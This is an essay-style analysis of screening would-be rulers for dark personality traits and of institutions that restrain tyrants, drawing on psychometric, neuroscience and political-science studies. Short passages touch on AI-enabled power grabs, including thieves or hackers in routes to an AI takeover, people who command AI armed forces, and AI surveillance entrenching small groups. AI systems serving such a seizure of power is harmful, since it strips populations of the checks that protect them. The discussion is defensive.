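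Studies of brain structure in psychopathy have given less consistent results than reviews of them suggest. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?*, Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues (2021) collected 38 studies that compared brain structure with scores on the Psychopathy Checklist. Of the 791 comparisons in these studies, 64% found no association, but only 9% of the results reported in 45 reviews of the same literature were null. Jalava and colleagues concluded that nobody should use these findings in court for now. A later study, *Associations of brain structure with psychopathy*, still describes the field as having few studies, small samples and results that often disagree.

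Bakiaj, Pantoja Muñoz and colleagues (2025), in *Unmasking the Dark Triad*, used machine learning to divide the brains of 201 German-speaking adults into 15 networks, four of which were related to dark traits. One, which overlaps with areas involved in reward, correlated with narcissism, and another, active when people think about themselves, correlated with Machiavellianism. We can't tell from these group correlations how often a scan would be right about a single person. The participants also rated their own traits in a questionnaire of 27 statements, so the scans could at best match what people were willing to admit.

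Even brain scans may be open to manipulation. In a 2013 study, Harma Meffert and colleagues scanned psychopathic offenders while they watched films of people hurting one another's hands. The offenders' brains reacted less than other people's, but most of the difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to empathise. A candidate who knew what the scan was for could presumably do the same unprompted.

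### Text and speech

Politicians produce enormous amounts of language, some of it from before they had much to hide, and a language model can read all of it cheaply. In *Scalable, context-sensitive psychiatric assessment with large language models and brief diaries*, Ringwald, Taxali and colleagues (2026) asked 108 adults to spend about a minute each day, for two or three weeks, describing the day's most significant event on video. Six language models rated the transcripts for five broad kinds of psychological problem. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.42 with the participants' own, which is impressive for half an hour of talk or less. But for antagonism, the kind closest to the dark traits, and one other kind, the models' ratings related differently to outside measures than the participants' ratings did, so the models may have been measuring something else.

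Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) got weaker results in *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, where they gave three models transcripts of 555 interviews with American adults. The models gave nearly the same scores when asked again, but no correlation with the interviewees' self-reports was above 0.27. They also rated far too many people as highly agreeable, an error that would make callous people easy to miss. These were fairly small models, and better ones might be more accurate.

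*Dark Personality Traits and Online Toxicity* (Cerulli, Tessa and colleagues, 2025) compared 114 Reddit users' answers to a questionnaire on dark traits with nearly 57,000 of their comments. Users who scored higher on dark traits more often admitted to being nasty online, but no dark trait predicted how toxic their comments were or any of the language features analysed. A sample of 114 would often miss a correlation below about 0.25, so a weak link may exist.

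A correlation of 0.42 would be too weak for reliable screening. If the ratings and the trait both followed bell curves, an employer who rejected the 10% of applicants whom the models rated worst would catch about a third of the people in the top 5% on the trait. About five in six of the rejected applicants would not be in that group. Catching 80% of the group while wrongly flagging only 10% of other people would require a correlation of about 0.8.

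None of these participants had a reason to deceive the models. A politician has speechwriters, and he could run every draft through the same models until they rated him as kind.

### Illustration: how often a flag would be right

Suppose that somebody does develop a test that catches 80% of malevolent people and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. If 5% of 1,000 candidates are malevolent, it flags 40 of the 50 malevolent people and 95 of the 950 others, so it is right about only 40 of the 135 people it flags, or 30%. In general, if *p* is the share of candidates who are malevolent,

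share of flags that are right = 0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

| Malevolent share of candidates | Flagged per 1,000 | Flagged people who are malevolent | Passed people who are malevolent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 107 | 7% | 0.2% |
| 5% | 135 | 30% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 275 | 73% | 6.9% |

The test is equally good in every row, but a flag is far more likely to be right in a group where malevolence is common. Nobody knows which row applies to candidates for supreme power. Even in the general population, the rate of malevolence depends on the definition. *What is malevolence?* describes a survey of 43,093 Americans in which 6.2% had narcissistic personality disorder under one rule and 1.0% under a stricter one. A flag would be right 35% of the time at the higher rate and 7% at the lower.

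Whether 30% is good enough depends on how the result is used. For a committee choosing one general from many good colonels, the last column matters most. Rejecting everyone flagged would cut the risk of appointing a malevolent one from 5% to 1.2%, but would be unfair to 95 harmless people. Using the same result to accuse people publicly would be disgraceful, because seven out of ten of those accused would be innocent.

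The 80% detection rate can also hide a much lower rate among candidates who are good at concealment. Suppose 40 of the 50 malevolent candidates are careless and the test catches 95% of them, while the other 10 are good at concealment and it catches only 20%. The test still catches 40 of the 50, but eight of the ten it misses are the controlled kind that Althaus and Baumann worry about most, and those eight now have a passing result as evidence of good character.

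A second test of the same quality could help, if Harris is right that the tests' errors can be unrelated. Rejecting only people who fail both tests would catch 64% of malevolent candidates and wrongly flag 1% of the others. If 5% of candidates are malevolent, 77% of those rejected would be malevolent. Rejecting anyone who fails either test would catch 96% but wrongly flag 19%. However, someone who can fool one test is probably better than average at fooling the other, in which case the second test would add much less.

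### Clearances, nuclear duties and the Goldwater Rule

Althaus and Baumann compare their proposal with top-secret security clearances. For these clearances, American investigators may interview an applicant's former spouses, friends and neighbours, read psychiatric records and use a polygraph. People accept this intrusion because the stakes are high. But Althaus has acknowledged that, as far as he knows, clearances mostly screen for impulsive behaviour such as crime and drug use, and would often miss strategic people. The process also exempts American presidents and members of Congress, who get access to secrets through their office.

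The US military's Personnel Reliability Program, which covers people who handle or control nuclear weapons, is closer to what Althaus and Baumann have in mind. A commander reviews each person's medical and service records before certifying them, and continues to monitor them afterwards. Colleagues must report worrying behaviour, and the commander can suspend someone immediately. In the 1970s and 1980s the services removed several thousand people a year, often for drug abuse. Continuous observation is a big advantage over a single test.

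Still, the programme looks for dependability, and a callous person with good self-control can be very dependable. In 2014 the Air Force implicated more than 90 missile launch officers at a Montana base in cheating on proficiency exams, although all had been certified as reliable. Many probably cheated because their commanders expected perfect scores, which suggests that people who pass this kind of screening can also become unreliable under ordinary pressure.

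The programme does not cover the person who gives the launch order. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him.

A professional ethics rule restricts American psychiatrists from answering such questions about politicians. In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked all 12,356 American psychiatrists on a mailing list whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican candidate, was psychologically fit to be president. Of the 2,417 who replied, 1,189 said he was not, and Goldwater later won a libel case against the publisher. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted what is now known as the Goldwater Rule, under which it is unethical for members to give a professional opinion on a public figure whom they haven't examined and who hasn't given permission.

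Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues criticised the Goldwater rule in 2018, partly because interviews add less to a diagnosis than assumed by psychiatrists, who can learn as much from records and from people who know the subject. This criticism is stronger for malevolent traits, because manipulators perform best in interviews. However, partisanship strongly affects how people rate politicians, and nobody examined Goldwater's critics for bias. In any case, the rule would not prevent screening, because candidates could agree to take a test and publish the results, as some now do with their tax returns.

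### People who never sit the test

Screening works only where someone else controls an appointment, so a coup leader can take power without passing a personality test. Screening could not have stopped Mao or Castro, who took power leading armies they had built themselves. It also would not stop a thief or a hacker in the routes to an AI takeover that Buhler describes.

Many people who seized power had first been appointed to a post by someone else. Salvador Allende made Augusto Pinochet commander of the Chilean army less than three weeks before the coup of September 1973. No one can say whether a test would have warned Allende, who chose Pinochet partly for his reputation for loyalty. Still, fairly few posts put someone in a position to overthrow a government. They include senior army commands and posts in the security services and the presidential guard. If AI systems take over the work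 of soldiers and officials, they will also include the posts of the handful of people who can train or command those systems.

*Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* favours testing people early, because it is easier to reject an applicant than to dismiss a colleague. That seems right for an AI laboratory, where a new engineer may soon have important access. An army would have to test again before each major promotion, since a lieutenant's results at 22 may not predict what he will be like as a general.

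Screening is harder in elections. A party could screen people before nominating them, but a little narcissism may help win votes, so a party that rejected such candidates might lose to one that accepted them. Althaus sees this as a social dilemma, since every party would be better off if all of them screened, but none wants to be the first to do so.

The benefit could still be considerable. In the earlier illustration, 23% of rulers had a strong dark trait. If every would-be ruler had to hold a screened post, and the test barred half of those with the trait and a tenth of the others, the odds that a ruler had the trait would fall from 0.306 to 0.306 × 0.5 / 0.9 = 0.17, and the share of rulers with it would fall to about 15%. If only half of would-be rulers had to hold such a post, the share would fall to about 19%. This calculation covers only dark traits, and gentle fanatics would still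 pass the test.

### How rulers could misuse the tests

Althaus and Baumann warn that governments might falsely brand their opponents as psychopaths. Soviet psychiatrists did something similar when they diagnosed many dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness whose supposed symptoms included stubbornness and a wish to reform society. The state locked these dissidents up in hospitals. One was Petro Grigorenko, a general who had defended the Crimean Tatars. American psychiatrists examined him after he left the country and found no mental illness.

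A scientific test would be harder to abuse than a vague diagnosis, but only if outsiders could check the results. Automatic ratings of text could be easier to abuse, because police could run them on everyone's messages. Someone who writes angrily about a corrupt governor may well score high on antagonism. A ruler could then punish dissent while claiming to protect the public from dangerous personalities.

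A dictator could also use an honest test to recruit callous people instead of screening them out, because, as Hayek argued, he needs assistants who will do anything.

Even well-meaning employers could do harm with these tests. Althaus and Baumann admit that testing might be unfair discrimination, since it would judge people by traits they did not choose instead of by what they have done. Employers already select for intelligence, which nobody chooses either, but a low intelligence score does not suggest that somebody is malevolent. One reader of their essay doubted that anyone would agree to take the test unless the consequences of failing were mild. Althaus replied that results should normally stay private and should bar people only from very influential positions.

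*What is malevolence?* similarly argues that demonising people with dark traits makes them harder to detect. If any dark trait is unforgivable, people will hide theirs, and their friends will be reluctant to consider that they might have one. It is easier to say that a colleague has a 30% chance of being dangerously callous, and should not run the security service, if this is not a verdict on his whole character. But voters can't act on confidential test results, and a ruler can lie about a private test much more easily than a public one.

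### Emulated minds and embryos

Althaus and Baumann consider screening for whole brain emulation, the copying of minds onto computers, which is not yet possible. The first people copied might have enormous influence, because their copies could multiply and work faster than anyone else. Althaus and Baumann therefore want careful screening of the first volunteers, but warn that competition among the copies could bring malevolent traits back. People with such traits may also be more likely to volunteer. In 2020 Michael Laakasuo and colleagues found that people high in Machiavellianism approved of mind uploading more than others did.

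The other idea is to screen embryos. Althaus and Baumann estimate that genes account for roughly 30 to 50% of the variation in adult personality. Clinics that already choose among embryos could avoid those with the highest genetic risk of dark traits, for example the top 1%. This would reduce the number of people with extreme dark traits while barely changing the average. Althaus and Baumann think screening would matter most if parents also began selecting for very high intelligence, because they believe no plausible benefit could justify the risk of a brilliant sadist.

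They do not advocate genetic enhancement, and say only that if it happens, it should not produce more malevolent people. They note that people have committed atrocities in the hope of breeding a better kind of human. They also warn that a government might select against all "antisocial tendencies", including independence and rebelliousness, and end up with a population that no longer resists. Shifting traits by more than one or two standard deviations could also do harm, since people who trust everyone are easy to exploit. They conclude that campaigning publicly for selection against malevolent traits would be premature.

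The science is also far from supporting genetic screening. Genetic scores add up the small effects of many genes, and Althaus and Baumann concede that the additive part of genetic influence on personality is probably small. A comment under *Genetic enhancement as a cause area* points out that some methods would not depend on it, such as choosing parents who score low on dark traits, but these would still require a test that parents cannot fake. Harris expects most adults flagged by genetic scores to be false positives. *Reasons for optimism about measuring malevolence* strongly supports screening in general but argues that its genetic uses have lower benefits and higher risks. Genetic selection would also be very slow to have an effect, since an embryo chosen today would be unlikely to run a country within forty years.

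Althaus has since become more pessimistic about technical solutions to the problem as a whole. He now puts more hope in investigative journalism, legal and financial help for whistleblowers, and teaching people how to recognise malevolent traits and what to do when they see them.

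## Institutions that block or restrain malevolent rulers

Unlike personality tests, institutions can restrain a ruler even if nobody has recognised what he is like. But most of the evidence about them comes from states with neighbours, where a journalist in danger could publish abroad and an overthrown government could ask for foreign help. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, protesters have never overthrown any of the most totalitarian regimes, and only a foreign invasion removed the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia. A global singleton has no neighbours, so a safeguard that works in Peru or Germany may fail under one. Safeguards that act before a seizure of global power are least affected, because the world still has many states at that point.

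### Stable democracy

A politician who loses an election can usually run again, so he has less reason to call out the army. A usurper in an established democracy also needs the cooperation of thousands of officials who are used to obeying the law.

*Deterring Dictatorship* (Boese, Edgell and colleagues, 2020) identifies 96 substantial and lasting declines in democracies, across 70 countries, between 1900 and 2019. Such declines were rare, but only 19 of the 96 ended without democratic breakdown, though some were still undecided. Countries with stronger constraints on the government were less likely to begin declining. Once a decline had begun, a long democratic history, durable courts and democratic neighbours were associated with democracy surviving. These are correlations, and some countries may have strong courts because their politicians already respect the rules.

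Democracy's recent decline is smaller than headlines suggest. Kaufman (2025) cites Freedom House ratings in which the number of "free" countries fell from 90 to 84 between 2013 and 2023. Treisman (2021) found that wealth and a long democratic history are associated with democratic survival, and estimated that a country with the income and past of the United States is extremely unlikely to return to authoritarianism. However, *Economic Inequality Threatens Democracy*, published by the American teachers' union AFT, reports that across more than 100 statistical models, income inequality predicted democratic erosion in this century better than national income did.

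A world democracy would be new and have no neighbours. It would also be extremely unequal, since the gap between rich and poor is wider worldwide than within almost any country.

Democracies rarely murder their opponents. One commenter on Althaus and Baumann's essay doubted that this is because democracy selects kinder leaders. The commenter thought Abraham Lincoln and Richard Nixon had plenty of malevolent traits but mostly refrained from political killing, perhaps because they had little to gain from it. If so, the leaders of a world democracy could be trusted not to kill opponents only while its checks lasted. If democracies do select kinder people, as Althaus and Baumann find plausible, some of that kindness might outlast the checks.

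### Divided armed forces

Many governments keep a second armed force, such as a presidential guard or a militarised police, so that no single general commands all the armed forces. De Bruin (2018), in *Preventing Coups d'état*, found that coup attempts against such governments are less likely to succeed. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État*, a review of her later book, describes the sixteen attempts she studied closely, of which twelve failed. The second force had good reason to resist because successful plotters might disband it. This incentive mattered more than the difficulty of coordinating several forces.

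However, De Bruin found that governments that divided their forces faced no fewer coup attempts, and that creating a new force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year. In Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, she explains that a rival force can make soldiers resentful, and that a contested coup may grow into a civil war. Powell's *Trading Coups for Civil War* (2014) found that, in general, efforts to prevent coups raise the risk of civil war.

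Dividing the armed forces also protects whoever is in office, including a tyrant. Saddam Hussein kept a Republican Guard alongside his regular army, which helps explain why no general overthrew him.

Some drawbacks of these measures would disappear in a singleton. *Leader Survival Strategies* (Powell 2017) cites studies in which the measures substantially weakened the state's military, but a world government has no foreign wars to lose. The main benefit could also disappear, because the soldiers De Bruin studied resisted partly out of fear for their own positions, and machines would not have that motive.

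People would therefore have to build the division into the machines. MacAskill suggests in *How to make the future better* that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* proposes requiring several independent authorisations for extreme military actions. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, who doubts that checks that evolved "to work at human speeds" will carry over to AI. A committee that meets weekly, for example, could not respond in time to a coup that takes an hour.

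### Whistleblowers and journalists

Every plot has helpers who might report it. Suppose 50 people know about a plot and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If legal protection and the promise of another job raised each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report would rise to 92%. If machines then replaced all but five of the helpers, it would fall to 23%, even with the same protection and job offers.

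Exposure works best against governments that try to hide their abuses. Althaus has argued that liberal democracies commit atrocities by evading their own safeguards, often through secrecy, as with the CIA's operations in the Cold War. Leaks are much less of a threat to a ruler who boasts of his cruelty.

Peru provides unusually exact evidence of how much an autocratic government fears journalists. In the 1990s President Alberto Fujimori's intelligence chief bribed judges, politicians and television owners, and kept records. The economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido later found that he paid a television owner about a hundred times what he paid a judge or a politician. In September 2000 a small cable channel outside his control broadcast a video of the intelligence chief bribing a congressman. Fujimori announced new elections within days, and in November he resigned by fax from Japan. But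 Fujimori had ruled for ten years by then, and the video came out only because somebody leaked it.

A singleton would make leaks harder to publish, because dissidents could not send manuscripts to a country outside the government's control. Alexander Solzhenitsyn's history of the Soviet camps, which no Soviet publisher could print, came out in Paris in 1973.

### Control of a decisive technology

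If the first group to develop a technology could use it to rule the world, the other contenders need a way to stop anyone from controlling it alone. Nuclear weapons are the nearest precedent. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* points out that uranium export controls and inspections slowed the spread of these weapons, so that only nine states have them. The paper compares computing power to uranium because it is perhaps the easiest ingredient of AI to monitor.

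A norm against unilateral control has to restrain the strongest contender, which is the hardest to restrain, and here the nuclear comparison is less encouraging. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five states keep their weapons, and it worked partly because both superpowers wanted it to. In 1946, when the United States was the only nuclear power, it proposed international control of atomic energy, but the Soviet Union rejected the terms.

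The norm also depends on the other contenders to enforce it. A singleton would absorb or defeat them, so they would need to settle who holds the technology before they gave up their independence.

### Lot, inheritance and competition

Rulers chosen by lot would on average be about as malevolent as everyone else, and so would hereditary rulers unless the founder passed on dark traits. Althaus and Baumann suggest in a footnote to their essay that either method may be better than fierce competition if competition favours ruthless people, and that good selection could do better than both. Selection lowers the share of rulers with a dangerous trait only if selectors reject people with that trait more often than others.

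Suppose, as in the earlier illustration, that 2% of people have a dangerous trait and that competition by force multiplies their odds by 15. Suppose also that careful selectors accept people with the trait only a fifth as often as they accept others.

| Method | Multiplier on the odds | Rulers with the trait |
|---|---|---|
| Lot, or inheritance from an ordinary founder | 1 | 2% |
| Competition by force | 15 | 23% |
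| Careful selection from the whole population | 0.2 | 0.4% |
| Careful selection among people who fought for power | 3 | 6% |

The same selectors do far worse than a lottery if they can choose only among people who fought their way into consideration. To match the lottery, they would have to accept candidates with the trait one-fifteenth as often as candidates without it.

A lottery would also pick believers in eternal punishment as often as they occur, which surveys suggest is much more often than 2%.

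Selection by lot suits some posts better than others. Classical Athens filled its council of 500 and most of its offices by lot but elected its generals, presumably because an incompetent general could lose a war. A world authority could use a lottery to fill a chamber that only approved or refused new powers. Nobody could campaign to join it, and its members would need judgement more than expertise. But they would depend on officials to explain the issues, and each founding party would need a way to check that nobody had rigged the draw.

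### Choosing founders together

If several powers founded a world authority together, their vetoes would probably keep out the most openly ruthless candidates, but the founders might not know what a candidate had hidden. Any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can block a candidate for Secretary-General, yet in 1971 the post went to Kurt Waldheim, who had hidden much of his wartime service as a German officer in the Balkans. Journalists exposed it in 1986, more than four years after he left the post.

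Institutions founded by former enemies also risk coups. According to Hamilton College's description of De Bruin's research, peace agreements that bring rebels into the state after a civil war can provoke coups because the existing elite fears losing status, and can also give the rebels resources to attempt one. Her examples are Burundi in 2001 and Guinea-Bissau in 1999. A world authority that grew out of a great war would have much the same problem.

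Vetoes could continue after the founding, but they protect bad arrangements as well as good ones. Suppose ten members must all agree before the authority takes a new power. If each has an even chance of accepting a dangerous one, all ten accept it about one time in a thousand. But if each has a 10% chance of blocking a measure that the world needs, only 35% of such measures pass. The one-in-a-thousand figure assumes that the members decide independently. If the same movement has recruited all ten, they provide only one veto.

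In eighteenth-century Poland, a single deputy could end a session of parliament and cancel everything the session had passed, and neighbouring monarchs paid deputies to do so. A world authority might therefore require unanimity for new powers but only a majority to remove an official, so that one bribed member could not block the removal.

If a province could defeat the central authority, the world would have no singleton, so checks on a ruler have to lie inside the top body, among members who each control something the others need. For example, each member might hold one of the keys that the armed forces need before they can act.

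### Term limits, removal and courts

Term limits work when ambitious colleagues have a reason to enforce them. Mexico's ruling party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000, often by rigging elections, yet every president from 1934 onwards left after six years. Even Gustavo Díaz Ordaz, whose troops shot student protesters in 1968, left on time. His colleagues were waiting for their turn, and enforcing the limit required neither an outside power nor a good president. Term limits of this kind are therefore one of the more promising safeguards for a singleton.

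Term limits are weak when nobody powerful expects to gain from them. China limited its presidents to two consecutive terms in 1982, and its legislature abolished the limit in 2018 by 2,958 votes to 2. Term limits would matter even more if life extension kept rulers from dying of old age.

Venice removed a ruler who was meant to serve for life. Its nobles chose their head of state, the doge, in ten rounds, half of which used lots, so that no family could easily arrange the result. In 1354 they chose Marino Falier this way. The following spring he plotted with sailors and craftsmen to kill leading nobles and make himself prince. Several plotters warned noblemen they wanted to save. The Council of Ten, a small court whose members served for one year, arrested Falier and had him beheaded.

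The Venetians had chosen an untrustworthy doge, but they had given him too little power to survive once his plot leaked. He needed his councillors' agreement for most decisions and had no army of his own. No foreign state intervened, so the case is more relevant to a singleton than cases that outsiders decided. However, the nobles were a fairly small class whose lives were at stake, so they had a stronger reason to act than most citizens of a world state would have.

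Judges have no troops, so their rulings matter only if other people obey them. In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over his secret tapes. He complied, with Congress already moving to impeach him, and resigned about two weeks later. A world court could have the same effect only if some other body were ready to remove a ruler who defied it.

### How Germany's safeguards failed

The German republic founded in 1919 had courts, elections, a free press and states with their own police. It also defeated coup attempts. In March 1920 rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed Wolfgang Kapp, a civil servant, as chancellor. The army's leaders would not fight them. But officials refused to carry out Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money and millions of workers went on strike, and he gave up within five days.

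Hitler took power from inside the government. The Communists and Nazis together won 13% of the vote in 1928 and 56% in 1933. Germany had proportional representation, which the political scientist Lee Drutman, cited in the essay on fanaticism, thinks reduces this kind of polarisation because a party that calls all the others evil will struggle to find coalition partners. Conservative politicians formed a coalition with Hitler anyway because they expected to control him.

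Germany lost its strongest local safeguard before Hitler took office. The state of Prussia had about three fifths of the country's population, its own large police force and a government hostile to the Nazis. In July 1932 the national chancellor, Franz von Papen, removed that government by emergency decree, and the constitutional court let the commissioners he had installed stay. When Hitler became chancellor six months later, his ally Hermann Göring took charge of the Prussian police.

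After a fire in the parliament building in February 1933, President Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended civil liberties. In March parliament voted by 444 to 94 to let Hitler's cabinet make laws without it. The Communist deputies were in custody or in hiding, and stormtroopers stood in the hall. This time the unions did not call a general strike, partly because about six million unemployed people could have replaced the strikers. Hitler abolished the unions in May and had banned every party but his own by July.

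Kapp's orders were plainly illegal, so officials could refuse them and still feel loyal to the state. Hitler held office legally and used legal powers for the decisive steps, so refusing him meant breaking the law.

### The capture of an authority founded by consent

Svolik's *Which Democracies Will Last?* (2014) found the same contrast in data on many countries. New democracies eventually become much safer from military coups, but not from takeovers by their own elected leaders. This supports Caplan's fear that somebody in office could turn a peacefully founded world government into a tyranny, perhaps long after its decent founders had died.

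A small annual risk adds up over a long period. Suppose an ambitious official has a one in a thousand chance each year of permanently capturing the authority. The chance that this happens within a thousand years is 63%. Keeping it below 10% would require an annual risk of about one in 9,500 or less, and no modern democracy has lasted long enough to demonstrate a risk anywhere near that low. A century without a takeover would also prove little. In *Authoritarian Reversals and Democratic Consolidation*, Svolik distinguishes democracies that have consolidated from those that survive only because of favorable circumstances.

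*Why Democracies Survive* makes a more hopeful argument, using evidence from 1920 to 2019. It finds that competition among political parties tends to sustain itself, and that even determined demagogues have had trouble stopping it. Parties could compete without foreign help, so this protection might survive the transition to a world state better than the protection that democratic neighbours provide.

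Citizens would also get some warning. Boese and colleagues note that would-be autocrats usually attack free expression and civil society (associations outside the government) first. *New 80k problem profile* leaves open whether to intervene at this stage or later, when the attempt looks more like a power grab. Germany's example favours acting early, since the unions had lost much of their strength by 1933. But the early steps are ambiguous, because governments sometimes restrict liberties in a real emergency and later restore them.

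Founders could also limit what any ruler may do. Althaus and his co-authors propose a founding charter for the period after advanced AI arrives, with a universal ban on deliberately inflicting extreme involuntary suffering. The ban would apply to both sadists and fanatics, and no one would have to diagnose them. The ban would still need an enforcer whom the ruler cannot replace.

### Safeguards that undermine one another

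Leaving powers with local governments gives people somewhere to organise against a bad central government, but local rulers can be cruel too, as when Southern states in America used their powers to defend slavery. Althaus et al. describe a similar dilemma for the distant future. If each group rules its own territory, fanatics can do as they like in theirs, and if everyone votes on common rules, fanatics might win the vote. Enforcing a ban on torture everywhere would require a strong central government, which a tyrant could take over.

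Watching for plotters has the same drawback. In 1933 Göring built the Gestapo out of Prussia's political police, who had kept files on extremists, including Nazis, for the republic. AI could make surveillance far more powerful, and Hadshar, in *Extreme power concentration*, warns that surveillance could help small groups entrench their rule. Having rival parties watch only the few people with access to decisive technology would be safer than monitoring everybody, though it would miss some plotters outside that group.

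Restraining one contender can also help a worse one. Suppose one project has a 60% chance of gaining decisive technology and a 5% chance that its leader is malevolent, while its rival has a 40% chance of winning and a 30% chance of a malevolent leader. The risk of a malevolent winner is 15%. If the first project obeys a rule that the second ignores, and its chance of winning drops to 40%, the risk rises to 20%. Rules avoid this problem if everyone can verify compliance, but such rules take longer to negotiate.

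Governments have often made the mistake of strengthening a dangerous group to weaken an enemy. The United States armed Islamist fighters against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and some of those fighters later formed the Taliban and al-Qaeda. Blocs racing for a decisive technology would have similar reasons to share it with unpleasant allies.

Althaus and Baumann credit the AI researcher Richard Ngo with the point that much of political science and political philosophy is already about keeping power out of the wrong hands. They infer that people have probably found and adopted many of the best measures, including the separation of powers and democracy, so another general study of checks and balances is less valuable than it would be in a neglected field. This reasoning applies less to armed forces made up of machines, or to courts in a state with no neighbours, because political scientists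 have had no such cases to study.
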